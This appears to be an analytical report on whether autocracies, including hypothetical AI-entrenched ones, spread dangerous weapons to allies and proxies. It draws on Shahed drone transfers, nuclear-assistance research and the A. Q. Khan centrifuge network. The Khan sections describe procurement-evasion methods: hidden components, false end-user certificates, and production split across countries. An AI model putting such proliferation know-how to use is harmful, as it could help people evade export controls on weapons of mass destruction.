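# Transfer of Dangerous Military and AI Capabilities from Autocracies to Allies and Proxies

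## The question and its terms

A capability transfer passes a weapon, the means to make it, or the use of a system from one actor to another by sale, gift, barter or leak. Governments of every kind make such transfers, to other states and to armed groups. A recent case is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies a preset route for hundreds of miles and explodes on its target. According to *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar and Errera, 2026), Iran began shipping it to Russia in August 2022 and soon afterwards licensed Russia to build it. Russian factories then improved it. In March 2026, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, US and European officials told the Associated Press that Russia was sending upgraded versions back. The Kremlin called reports of such deliveries false, and one European official said their country had not been able to confirm them. Iran does seem to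 have wanted the drones. Ynet's *Iran seeks Russia's jet-powered upgrade of its Shahed drones* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Iran requested advanced Russian models the same year.

Iran and Russia are autocracies, states whose people cannot vote their rulers out. Such rulers can still lose power through coups, uprisings and botched successions. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that future rulers could use AI to prevent these and hold power indefinitely. The question is whether such a state would spread dangerous capabilities, including AI, to its allies and proxies, and whether doing so would raise the risk of catastrophe for people far beyond its borders. Democracies arm other countries too, so the answer depends partly on how the state's behavior would compare with what other governments already do.

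### Forms of transfer

Transfers differ in how much the supplier can take back afterwards. The supplier can take back the most when it provides a service, keeping the equipment and sharing only what the equipment produces. *Russia Sending Drones to Iran, Western Intelligence Says* (Judah, Foy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia did this when it gave Iran satellite imagery. The supplier can end such an arrangement overnight. In early 2026, Russian troops in Ukraine lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, after Ukraine asked the company to help shut them out, Ukrainian officials told the Associated Press. The troops still had their terminals, but the drones that depended on the terminals lost their navigation and their link to commanders. Hosted access to an AI model, meaning use of a model that runs on the supplier's computers, lets the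 supplier cut off the user in the same way and also watch what the user does.

Advice is also a service, but a supplier cannot switch it off in this way. The Moscow Times' *Russia Helping Iran With 'Advanced Drone Tactics'* (2026) relayed a CNN report that Russia was passing on targeting methods from its war in Ukraine. If Russia stopped the lessons, Iranian crews would still know what they had already been taught.

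A supplier gives up a finished weapon permanently, but the recipient's stocks run down. A one-way attack drone destroys itself in use, so the buyer has to reorder, and the supplier can refuse. For longer-lived weapons, the supplier can withhold spare parts and ammunition. Each transfer also leaves the supplier with fewer weapons for its own use. A US defence official told the Associated Press that every munition Russia sends to Tehran is one it cannot launch at Ukraine.

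A kit is a set of parts for the recipient to assemble. Russia's factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, assembled its first drones from Iranian components. Bondar and Errera write that these drones were virtually identical to the imported ones except for a letter painted on the wingtips. As long as the recipient lacks a substitute for even one part, the supplier can halt assembly by ending deliveries.

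In a production transfer, the supplier provides designs, tooling and training that let the recipient make the weapon itself. Training matters because manufacturing relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and that blueprints do not convey. Iran's drone deal with Russia, worth about $1.75 billion, grew into a production transfer. DroneXL's *Iran's drone blueprint gave Russia a mass-production weapon* (2026) summarises an analysis by Amy McAuliffe, a former assistant director of the CIA, that lists blueprints, technology and continuing technical support among the things Iran provided. Of these, Iran could have withdrawn only the support. A second Russian factory was soon building a version of the drone with a Chinese engine and a Russian flight controller and warhead.

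The most lasting form is a design file, such as a set of drawings, a piece of software, or the model weights of an AI system (the numbers that make up the trained model). The supplier cannot take the file back, but it keeps its own copy, whereas Russia gives up a munition when it transfers one. The recipient can make further copies just as easily. A file is also harder for an enemy to destroy than a factory, because it survives wherever someone has stored a copy. A lasting transfer may still be useless. Drawings may not lead to a weapon without trained workers, and model weights do nothing until someone runs them on enough computing power.

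Capabilities also spread without transfers. The Shahed's original Iranian engine is a reverse-engineered clone of the German Limbach L550E, and Bondar and Errera list the United States and China among the countries that have since produced their own drones modeled on the Shahed. A recipient that could copy a weapon unaided gains time from a transfer and perhaps little else, so the harm a supplier does depends on what the recipient could have done alone.

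### Allies, customers and proxies

In this report, an ally is a state that the supplier has a lasting political or military interest in keeping strong, with or without a treaty. A paying customer is a buyer whose money or goods are the main reason for the deal. A proxy is an armed non-state group that a state supports and uses against that state's enemies. The supporting state is the proxy's sponsor.

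Relationships can move between these categories. Iran supplied Russia with thousands of missiles and more than 300,000 artillery shells for the war in Ukraine, according to *At Arm's Length* (2026), a piece of student journalism from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. When Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, Iran got little more than private phone calls in return, which suggests that Russia had been a customer. Less than a year later, according to officials, Russia was sending Iran drones and helping it choose targets, which is closer to how an ally behaves. One official, however, thought the drone shipment might be a largely symbolic gesture to keep up relations. It makes more sense to ask what a supplier wanted from a particular transfer than to assign each country to a permanent category.

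The first group to use the Shahed in combat was a proxy, the Iran-backed Houthi insurgents of Yemen, who fired it at Saudi Arabia in 2019. A sponsor that works through a proxy can hurt an enemy without attacking it directly. It also complicates attribution, which means finding out who carried out an attack and who supplied the means.

Onward transfer occurs when the recipient of a capability passes it, often in improved form, to a third party or back to the supplier. One possible example is the Iranian-made Shahed drone that struck RAF Akrotiri, a British air base in Cyprus, in early March 2026. Citing The Times of London, Cyprus Mail's *Drone which hit Cyprus contained Russian technology* (2026) reported that the drone carried a Russian Kometa-B navigation unit, a jam-resistant device that Ukrainians had first seen in Russian drones the previous December. Euromaidan Press (2026) wrote that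 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran sponsors, had launched it. If both reports are right, a Russian component passed through Iran to a non-state group and was used against a British base within about three months of that first sighting. Neither report establishes whether Russia knew where its component would end up.

### What an entrenched AI autocracy is

An entrenched AI autocracy is a state whose rulers use AI to make their removal from within very unlikely for an indefinite time. None exists today. The idea comes from work on what would allow a dictatorship to last. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, names three things that have brought totalitarian regimes down: defeat by outsiders, resistance at home, and the death or departure of the leader. AI could help a ruler deal with the last two. Surveillance systems could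 find dissidents before they organise, and autonomous weapons could put an army under one person's control. A ruler could also direct an AI system to keep pursuing the same goals after the ruler's death. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that as AI replaces human work, the people who control it need fewer and fewer others.

The definition leaves out defeat by outsiders. A regime could be safe from its own subjects and still have powerful foreign enemies, who would be the main reason to consider arming allies and proxies. The definition also leaves open how the regime began. Forethought, a research group, judges in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to use AI to seize power, and that they could do so even in an established democracy. An entrenched regime might then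 inherit a democracy's arsenal and alliances.

Entrenchment in a single country might not last. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib's *What the future* (2005) that a totalitarian state needs reliable successors, but that while free countries exist it must either expose those successors to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He therefore saw movement towards world government as the great political danger. An AI system that takes over from the dictator might escape this dilemma, since contact with foreigners would not demoralise it. But it would have to keep its goals fixed while also keeping up with rivals abroad, and whether a system can do both for decades is an open technical question.

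80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. That estimate covers a regime that emerges, comes to dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and then entrenches itself permanently. An entrenched AI autocracy, as defined here, doesn't need to dominate that much of the world, so its likelihood could be higher than the estimate.

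### Existential catastrophe and existential risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three kinds: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". A totalitarian government that ruled the whole world for an extremely long time would create such a dystopia.

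An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord proposed measuring a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall if the condition were removed for the coming century. For war between great powers, he guessed about a tenth. He also called the idea dangerous, because almost anything people already care about can be presented as a risk factor, which draws attention away from the specific threats that few people work on.

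A dictatorship in one country would probably fall on the risk-factor side of this divide. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that humanity's "potential" is best understood as expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She concludes that a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown should still count, so a regime does not have to be unbreakable to qualify. But her examples of totalitarian catastrophe all cover the entire world. A regime that rules one country, even forever and with great cruelty, leaves the rest of humanity free to flourish and perhaps to outlast it. To threaten everyone's future, it has to act beyond its borders, for example by supplying others with the means of mass killing.

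The distinction is less clear when the country is a great power. 80,000 Hours suggests that a totalitarian regime entrenched in one of the world's most powerful states might control a significant fraction of humanity's future, for instance by influencing how states govern space. It thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long term. Ord, discussing a different case, said an event that halved humanity's potential would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not specify how large a "large fraction" must be, so someone could reasonably classify an entrenched superpower either way. Its transfers would matter in both cases, since they could raise the risk of extinction or collapse on top of whatever the regime did at home.

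### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting an entrenched AI autocracy to endanger the world through its transfers needs all of the following to be true.

1. **The regime holds a dangerous capability.** This means a weapon, or an AI system, that could contribute to a global catastrophe: harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity eventually recovers.
2. **It has motives to share it.** These have to outweigh its motives for keeping the capability to itself.
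3. **Recipients can use what they get.** They need the skills, materials and computing power, or a supplier willing to make up the shortfall.
4. **The regime loses control of it.** A recipient passes the capability on, or uses it in a way that the regime did not intend or cannot stop.
5. **The result adds materially to the chance of global catastrophe.** The comparison is with a world where the regime shared nothing and the capability spread only by copying, leaks and other suppliers.

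If each premise has a four-in-five chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has about a one-in-three chance of holding.

The Shahed fits the middle of this list much better than the ends. Iran had reasons to sell, Russia could use what it bought, and Iran lost control of the design. But the version Iran first supplied carries a 118-pound warhead, which is too small to threaten humanity's long-term potential, however many buyers acquire it. Cases like this provide evidence about how and why autocracies share weapons, but little evidence about whether the same governments would share something far more destructive.

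The second and fourth premises are also in tension. A ruler who foresees losing control of a capability has a reason not to share it, so the more obvious the danger in the fourth premise, the weaker the motive in the second. Hosted access could ease that tension for the ruler, because the recipient can use the system while the supplier remains able to cut off access. It would also make the fourth premise harder to satisfy, at least for onward transfer of the system itself. However, cutting off access would not undo what the recipient did before the supplier noticed, or recover any weapon design or other output the recipient had already saved.

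## Why governments hand over dangerous capabilities, and which governments do

An entrenched AI autocracy would need reasons to share a dangerous capability. Nuclear technology is the closest precedent, because a government that helps another country develop a bomb may be arming a future enemy, yet several governments have done so. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) concluded that strategy explains their choices much better than money does.

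Kroenig studies sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defines in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) as helping to design or build a nuclear weapon, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helping to build plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel to extract plutonium. Missiles, bombers and ordinary reactors don't count. He included a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it.

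### Who loses when the bomb spreads

The theory in *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010), a talk published by the Cato Institute, starts from the premise that a new nuclear state mostly harms powerful states. Kroenig calls a state powerful relative to another country if it could invade that country with ground troops. Once that country has nuclear weapons, the powerful state can no longer safely invade it or credibly threaten to. Regional crises become more dangerous, and the powerful state is likely to be pulled into them because its forces can reach the area. It must spend diplomatic, military and intelligence effort on containing the problem. It also loses influence over countries that no longer need its protection because they have their own deterrent.

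A state that could never have invaded the recipient loses almost none of this, and it may even gain if the new arsenal constrains a rival stronger than itself.

Kroenig derives three predictions. A state is more likely to help another build nuclear weapons when it is weak relative to the recipient, since it gives up no military option of its own. It is also more likely to help when the two share an enemy, because the transfer then hurts that enemy. It is less likely to help if it relies on a superpower for its security. A superpower can send forces anywhere, so nuclear weapons in any country constrain it, and it presses other governments not to spread them. A state that needs its protection will often decide against the transfer to avoid a dispute.

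French help to Israel fits all three. According to Carnegie (2010), a summary of a discussion between Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, France was worried about the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who was meddling in French-ruled Algeria and was Israel's main adversary. Between 1959 and 1965 France reportedly gave Israel weapon designs, let Israeli scientists watch a French nuclear test, and helped build the reprocessing plant at Dimona. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but France was building its own arsenal and could risk annoying Washington. China had a similar reason to help Pakistan, since both feared India. It gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment, and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs.

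Soviet help to China fits these conditions less well. The Soviet Union shared an enemy with China and relied on no superpower for its security, but it was much the stronger of the two and had a long land border with China, so the first condition counted against helping. Yet from 1958 to 1960 it provided key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig attributes this partly to Moscow's fear that the United States would attack China after a crisis over Taiwan. For about two years, the shared enemy seems to have outweighed the difference in power. The Soviet leadership soon changed its mind about China, but it could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and by 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were shooting at each other along the border.

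Kroenig tested the theory more broadly with data on possible suppliers and recipients from 1951 to 2000. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) reports that all three predictions held up. States that had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to be suppliers. Economic motives appeared to matter little.

The theory implies that a rising power such as China should become less willing to spread nuclear weapons as it becomes able to send forces further abroad, because distant arsenals will start to constrain it too. Kroenig suggested in 2008 that this might already be contributing to the decline in China's sensitive nuclear exports. He was more worried about North Korea, because the Soviet collapse had left it without a superpower patron that it might offend by spreading nuclear weapons.

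### The case for money

Governments that supply nuclear technology have often charged little or nothing for it. The Soviet Union, for example, "loaned" China the parts for its plants. Along with the statistics, this gives Kroenig a good reply to the many analysts who had assumed that suppliers act out of economic need. Belfer Center's *Exporting the Bomb*, a summary of his book, describes their view that governments in dire need sell the technology for hard currency and ignore the danger. But a government desperate for cash would not give away the most valuable thing it has to sell.

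This evidence may not be enough to rule out money as a motive, because the data contain very few transfers, and a statistical test on so few events can easily miss a real effect.

 

National economic figures also don't measure private greed. Albright told the Carnegie audience that profit was the main motive for members of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It is also hard to name a shared enemy for some of the transfers, such as Italy's help to Iraq from 1976 and West Germany's help to Brazil from 1979. Neither supplier could have invaded its customer, but the same is true of most pairs of distant countries. Both suppliers were also under American protection, which should have discouraged them from helping. Commerce seems the likelier motive in these two cases.

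Evidence from civilian nuclear trade favours Kroenig's explanation. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that governments signed between 1950 and 2000, a far larger sample than the weapons-related transfers provide. He argues that governments use this aid to strengthen allies and to build ties with the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also use it to support other democracies.

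Money matters more in the trade in conventional weapons. Sezer and Gumrukcu (2026) report in *Turkey targets more defence sales as West rearms, alliances shift* that Turkey now supplies nearly 40 countries, many of which see its weapons as cheaper, quicker to arrive and more adaptable than the alternatives. Turkey can't share an enemy with all of them. Governments plausibly sell weapons for money when those weapons are unlikely to hurt them, and become choosier as the weapons get more dangerous. If so, the large volume of conventional arms sales is a poor guide to how freely a government would share a catastrophic capability.

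### Democracies and autocracies in the nuclear record

None of Kroenig's three conditions concerns the supplier's form of government, but his list of cases up to 2000, with twelve recipients and six suppliers, can show whether autocracies supplied more. The table below groups the cases by supplier and adds whether each supplier belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and forbids members to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

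| Supplier | Recipients and start of help | Government | Treaty member at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) | Democracy | No; joined in 1992 |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) | Democracy | Yes |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) | Democracy | Yes |
| Soviet Union | China (1958) | Autocracy | Treaty did not yet exist |
| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) | Autocracy | No; joined in 1992 |
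| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) | Counted as autocracy | No; never joined |

Democracies were the supplier in seven of these fourteen supplier-recipient pairs. Pakistan had elected governments for part of the period, and treating it as a democracy in 1997 would raise the democratic count from seven to nine.

An even split among fourteen cases is weak evidence of how often the suppliers are democracies in general. A 95% confidence interval for the democratic share would run from about 23% to 77% if the cases were independent, which they are not, because France accounts for five of them. Democracies were the suppliers in two of the other nine.

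The count also leaves out governments that could have helped but chose not to. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands all had enrichment or reprocessing technology during these decades, and none of them appears as a supplier. Few autocracies had anything to share, so a capable autocracy may have been more likely to supply than a capable democracy, even though the totals are equal. Some secret transfers may also be missing from the count. Kroenig thinks this is not a serious problem, because secret transfers generally come to light within a few years. But a government without a free press or an opposition can more easily hide a transfer, so any cases he missed are more likely to have autocratic suppliers.

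The timing of the transfers is more revealing than their total. All seven democratic transfers began by 1980. Of the other seven, only the Soviet one began before then. By the 1980s the western suppliers had largely stopped, while China and then Pakistan were starting. An observer in 1980 would have concluded from the record that democracies were the main danger, but the following twenty years alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

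Membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide than regime type to which governments supplied nuclear help. Only Italy and West Germany were members when they began to help, and the treaty permits the sale of civilian plants under international inspection. The other twelve transfers came from governments outside it. This doesn't prove that the treaty restrained anyone, because a government that wanted to keep selling had a reason to stay out. But regime type can't explain the large change in France's behaviour, because France remained a democracy throughout.

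The transfers also differed in seriousness. Most of those by democracies involved reprocessing plants, which can serve civilian as well as military programmes. Three suppliers are known to have passed on a weapon design: France to Israel, China to Pakistan, and Pakistan to Libya. Two of the three were autocracies, but three cases are far too few to support a generalisation.

### Armed drones and the Missile Technology Control Regime

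Armed drones have spread more recently and to more countries. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) examined which countries sought armed drones and which obtained them between 1994 and 2019. Up to 2010, a country's form of government made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to seek and to obtain them. The researchers attribute the change to China's entry as an exporter, which made drones easier to get, especially for non-democracies.

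*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an essay by the same three political scientists reprinted in Majalla, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of these bought from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democratic when they first acquired them. Over the same years, the United States exported armed drones only to France. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

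These results concern the buyers' form of government. The suppliers compared are mostly two countries, one autocratic and one democratic, which also differed in the agreements they had joined. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement from 1987 that aims to stop the spread of missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction. Under its strictest rules, members are supposed to avoid exporting Category I systems, which can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres, in most circumstances. The rules extend to drones because most drones in 1987 flew one-way missions as targets for missile tests or made very short surveillance flights, so they seemed closer to missiles than to aircraft.

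China never became a member, but it says it follows the guidelines and that its export models fall just below the Category I limits. It also sets fewer conditions for buyers than the United States does. American policy from 2015 required buyers to respect international law and not to use drones unlawfully against their own people, and Washington could withhold spare parts and ammunition from those who broke the rules. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, called it a selling point that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies."

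Comparing more countries makes it easier to separate the effects of belonging to the control regime from those of a country's form of government. Israel, a democracy outside the regime, sold drones to autocratic Azerbaijan for years. Turkey is a member but has still become a major drone exporter, partly because its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, is too small for Category I, which the regime controls most tightly. Russia is also a member. The Shahed-type drones it reportedly sent to Iran fly much further than 300 kilometres, but the original Shahed's warhead weighs only about a tenth of the payload limit. A member can therefore spread many effective weapons without exporting anything in Category I.

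American reluctance to sell drones may have changed who sold them more than how many countries got them. New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate, Authoritarian Regimes Profit* argues that China, Iran and Turkey filled the gap left by the United States, and that American partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates turned to China. These buyers were China's customers rather than its allies. They would probably have bought American drones, with more conditions attached, if the United States had been willing to sell them.

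### The drone market up to 2026

The United States has since loosened its rules. In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the regime so that drones flying slower than 800 kilometres per hour no longer counted as Category I. Army Recognition's *US Drone Policy Reform Confronts Chinese UAV Influence and Reinforces Allied Defense* reports a further step in September 2025, when the State Department confirmed that it would assess long-range drone exports in the same way as fighter aircraft exports.

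The war in Ukraine then transformed the trade. Using data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, ranks the United States as the largest exporter of military drones over the past few years. *Hoe Turkije de grootste exporteur van militaire drones ter wereld werd*, from the Belgian magazine MO*, ranks Turkey first. On either ranking, a change of policy and a war in Europe were enough to take the United States from a single foreign customer to a leading position in the market while it remained a democracy.

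According to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), China has required export licences since 18 November 2026 for drones with specified characteristics and for certain autopilots, engines and production technologies. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that the revision tightens the rules for some higher-risk goods and relaxes them for products now common in civilian use. Beijing cites non-proliferation among its reasons. Licensing gives the government a say over each sale, which it could use to keep drones out of a war or to favour the side it prefers.

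Buyers have also passed drones on to forces in wars where the manufacturer's government was not the direct supplier. In Sudan's civil war, according to Lawfare, the United Arab Emirates supplied Chinese-made drones to the rebel Rapid Support Forces, while Egypt sent Turkish-made ones to the army. Iran supplied the army with its own models. All three countries sent drones despite a United Nations arms embargo.

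No treaty deals with the problem as a whole. SIPRI (2026) notes that countries are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before, and that the Missile Technology Control Regime and similar agreements cover only parts of the threat. No binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones.

Democracies export far more major weapons than autocracies. SIPRI puts the American share of the world total for 2021–25 at 42% and the French share at 9.8%, compared with 6.8% for Russia and 5.6% for China. Eight of the ten largest exporters are democracies, and together they account for about three-quarters of the trade. Iran's share was only 0.3%. SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026) reports that 73% of Iran's exports went to Russia, 17% to Venezuela and 9.1% to the Houthis, an armed non-state group. A small exporter can do disproportionate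 harm if it supplies recipients that others refuse.

### Personalist rulers

Autocracies differ in how much power the leader holds alone. In a party regime, senior officials can restrain the leader and sometimes replace him, as Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments, policy and the security forces. Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks, in *Making It Personal* (2014), found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely than other governments to pursue nuclear weapons. They argued that personalist rulers see the bomb as a way to protect their own hold on power, and that few people around them can block the project.

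Kroenig found in *Importing the Bomb* that each additional point of democracy on a twenty-point scale went with a 12% higher risk of acquiring nuclear weapons. His results and those of Way and Weeks can both be true, because he measured who got the bomb and they measured who tried. Iraq spent many billions of dollars and attempted several methods of enrichment between 1981 and 1991, but never built a weapon. Libya bought equipment and a bomb design from Pakistan and later gave up its programme. If personalist rulers want such weapons more than others do but are worse at building them, they have a strong reason to look for a foreign supplier.

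It is less clear that personalist rulers are readier to supply capabilities to others. A ruler whom no official can overrule should find it easier to give a capability away, just as he finds it easier to pursue one. That could matter for an entrenched AI autocracy, where AI might have replaced many of the officials who would otherwise object. So far, the nuclear record offers little support for this idea. The Soviet Union and China were party regimes when they supplied nuclear technology, while Libya and North Korea, both under highly personal rule, appear in Kroenig's list only as recipients. North Korea may have helped Syria build a nuclear reactor between 2001 and 2007, and it has sold missiles abroad, but Kroenig's definition excludes both reactors and missiles.

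## The A. Q. Khan network: nuclear technology sold through insiders

Kroenig lists Pakistan as the supplier in three nuclear transfers, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. All three went through Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist in charge of Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, and people still disagree about how much of this trade his government approved. If Khan was acting for himself, the cases are better evidence of how governments lose control of nuclear technology than of why they share it.

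Khan mainly sold gas centrifuges and the means to make them. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed, which pushes the slightly heavier atoms outwards and lets the operator draw off gas richer in uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through long chains of centrifuges, called cascades. Reactor fuel needs about 5% uranium-235, and an operator who continues the process can reach the far higher level needed for a bomb.

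### From URENCO to Pakistan

In May 1972 Khan started work at a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a consortium that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 URENCO's Dutch partner gave him the designs of two advanced German centrifuges to translate, and for 16 days nobody supervised him. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

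The contacts may have mattered as much as the blueprints. Khan's buyers took the drawings to URENCO's suppliers and asked for a price. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) describes how they would offer $1,500 if a businessman asked for $1,000, which won him over and gave him a reason to keep quiet. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) lists 15 techniques that Pakistan and other buyers used, such as hiding one critical component in a long order of useless goods or buying a single sample together with the machine tools to copy it. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, and by the mid-1980s it had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

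Western governments knew some of this. Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined the firm, and American officials, who wanted to keep monitoring him, twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him.

By the mid-1980s Khan was also developing a better centrifuge, the P-2. Its rotor, the tube that spins inside the casing, was made of a very strong steel instead of the aluminium used in the older P-1. The shift to the new design left Pakistan with spare P-1 machines and parts. *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a dossier that Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), traces the export business to this surplus and to an almost complete lack of supervision. General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler from 1977 to 1988, left Khan alone as long as he produced results. Only the president could question Khan's shipments. The laboratory's security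 staff reported to Khan, and their job was to keep foreign spies out. Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and apparently nobody in the government noticed.

### Iran, Iraq and North Korea

Iran first approached the Pakistani government. Zia's aides said he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial. Iran then dealt with Khan's associates, though it is unclear which side approached the other first. In 1987 Iranian officials met the Dubai trader Mohamed Farouq and his Sri Lankan nephew, Buhary Syed Ali Tahir, and received a one-page handwritten list of items for sale. The list included a disassembled sample centrifuge, production drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, and auxiliary equipment, at prices that reportedly ranged from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars.

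Iran paid the network about $3 million. Khan was not at the meeting, and Corera says he received less than a quarter of the money. Iran later told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had received drawings and some components of two disassembled centrifuges. The IAEA judged this consistent with its other evidence in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). The network also supplied 15 pages on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making the core of a bomb. Iran says it never asked for them.

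Iran made little progress with the drawings. By its own account it had only three researchers on the project until 1993, and it struggled to make reliable parts for most of the decade. In 1993 it agreed to a second deal, for the components of 500 P-1 centrifuges, and made a first payment of $3 million. Deliveries began in 1994. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. After the Iranians complained about the quality, the network gave them a full set of P-2 drawings in 1996 as compensation.

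Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, calculate that 500 P-1 machines could produce only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. The machines were more useful as models to copy. Iran admits to 13 meetings with the network's intermediaries between 1994 and 1999, at which it could ask for technical advice. That advice was probably valuable, since Iran had managed little with the drawings alone.

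In 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary offered the Iraqis Khan's enrichment technology and a bomb design for $5 million in advance and a 10% commission on everything they bought. The Iraqis suspected a sting by Western intelligence, and the Gulf War ended the discussion. Iraq had just fought an eight-year war against Iran, which was already Khan's customer. Kroenig's theory predicts that suppliers will arm the enemies of their enemies, but the offer of nuclear technology to both sides of a recent war suggests that Khan was looking for buyers.

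Khan also helped North Korea in the late 1990s, but his foreign partners seem to have had no part in it. Pervez Musharraf, who took power in Pakistan in 1999, wrote in 2006 that Khan had supplied nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, a flow meter, special oils, and coaching that included visits to secret plants. A year earlier, Musharraf had put the number of centrifuges at "probably a dozen". No price is known. Many analysts believe North Korea supplied missiles partly in exchange for the centrifuges, but Pakistan insists it paid for the missiles in cash.

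A dozen or two centrifuges could not have made enough uranium for a bomb, but Khan reportedly also gave North Korea a shopping list so that it could order from other suppliers directly. In April 2003 French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal with 22 tonnes of aluminium tubing on board. North Korea had been seeking 200 tonnes, enough for the casings of 3,500 to 4,000 centrifuges.

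### The Libyan order

Khan's first known offer was to Libya, in January 1984. Libyan officials turned it down because they thought the technology was beyond them, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Khan and Libya made a deal in 1991, but the United Nations imposed an embargo the next year and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for another 200.

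The network then sent Libya two P-2 centrifuges as samples in September 2000. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that one lacked the coating that stops uranium gas from corroding the metal. Libya nevertheless ordered 5,000 P-2 machines and then raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for roughly ten weapons a year. Libya paid the network at least $100 million in all, according to the United States. The network also agreed to supply 20 tonnes of uranium gas but delivered less than two.

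In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents for a 1960s Chinese bomb design, which Libya described as a bonus. The documents were still in an Islamabad dry cleaner's bag when Libya surrendered them. The design was about 95% complete, but some key drawings of the explosive lenses were missing. The IISS dossier says Libya probably could not have filled the gaps, but Iraq, Iran or North Korea probably could have.

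Each P-2 has about 100 different parts, so 10,000 machines required about a million components. Khan couldn't make them at home because, as David Albright told Pollack (2012) in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, people would have noticed if his own workshops had started producing on that scale. Tahir, by then Khan's chief lieutenant, split the work among firms in many countries and ran it from Dubai.

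| Place | Contribution to the Libyan order |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and sample machines |
| Dubai | Ordering, storage, and repackaging of goods that arrived with false end-user certificates |
| Malaysia | 14 types of aluminium component, about 15% of all parts, from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) |
| Singapore | Partly machined aluminium for the centrifuge parts, bought from European and Russian suppliers |
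| Switzerland | Motor housings |
| Turkey | Centrifuge motors and the power supplies to drive them |
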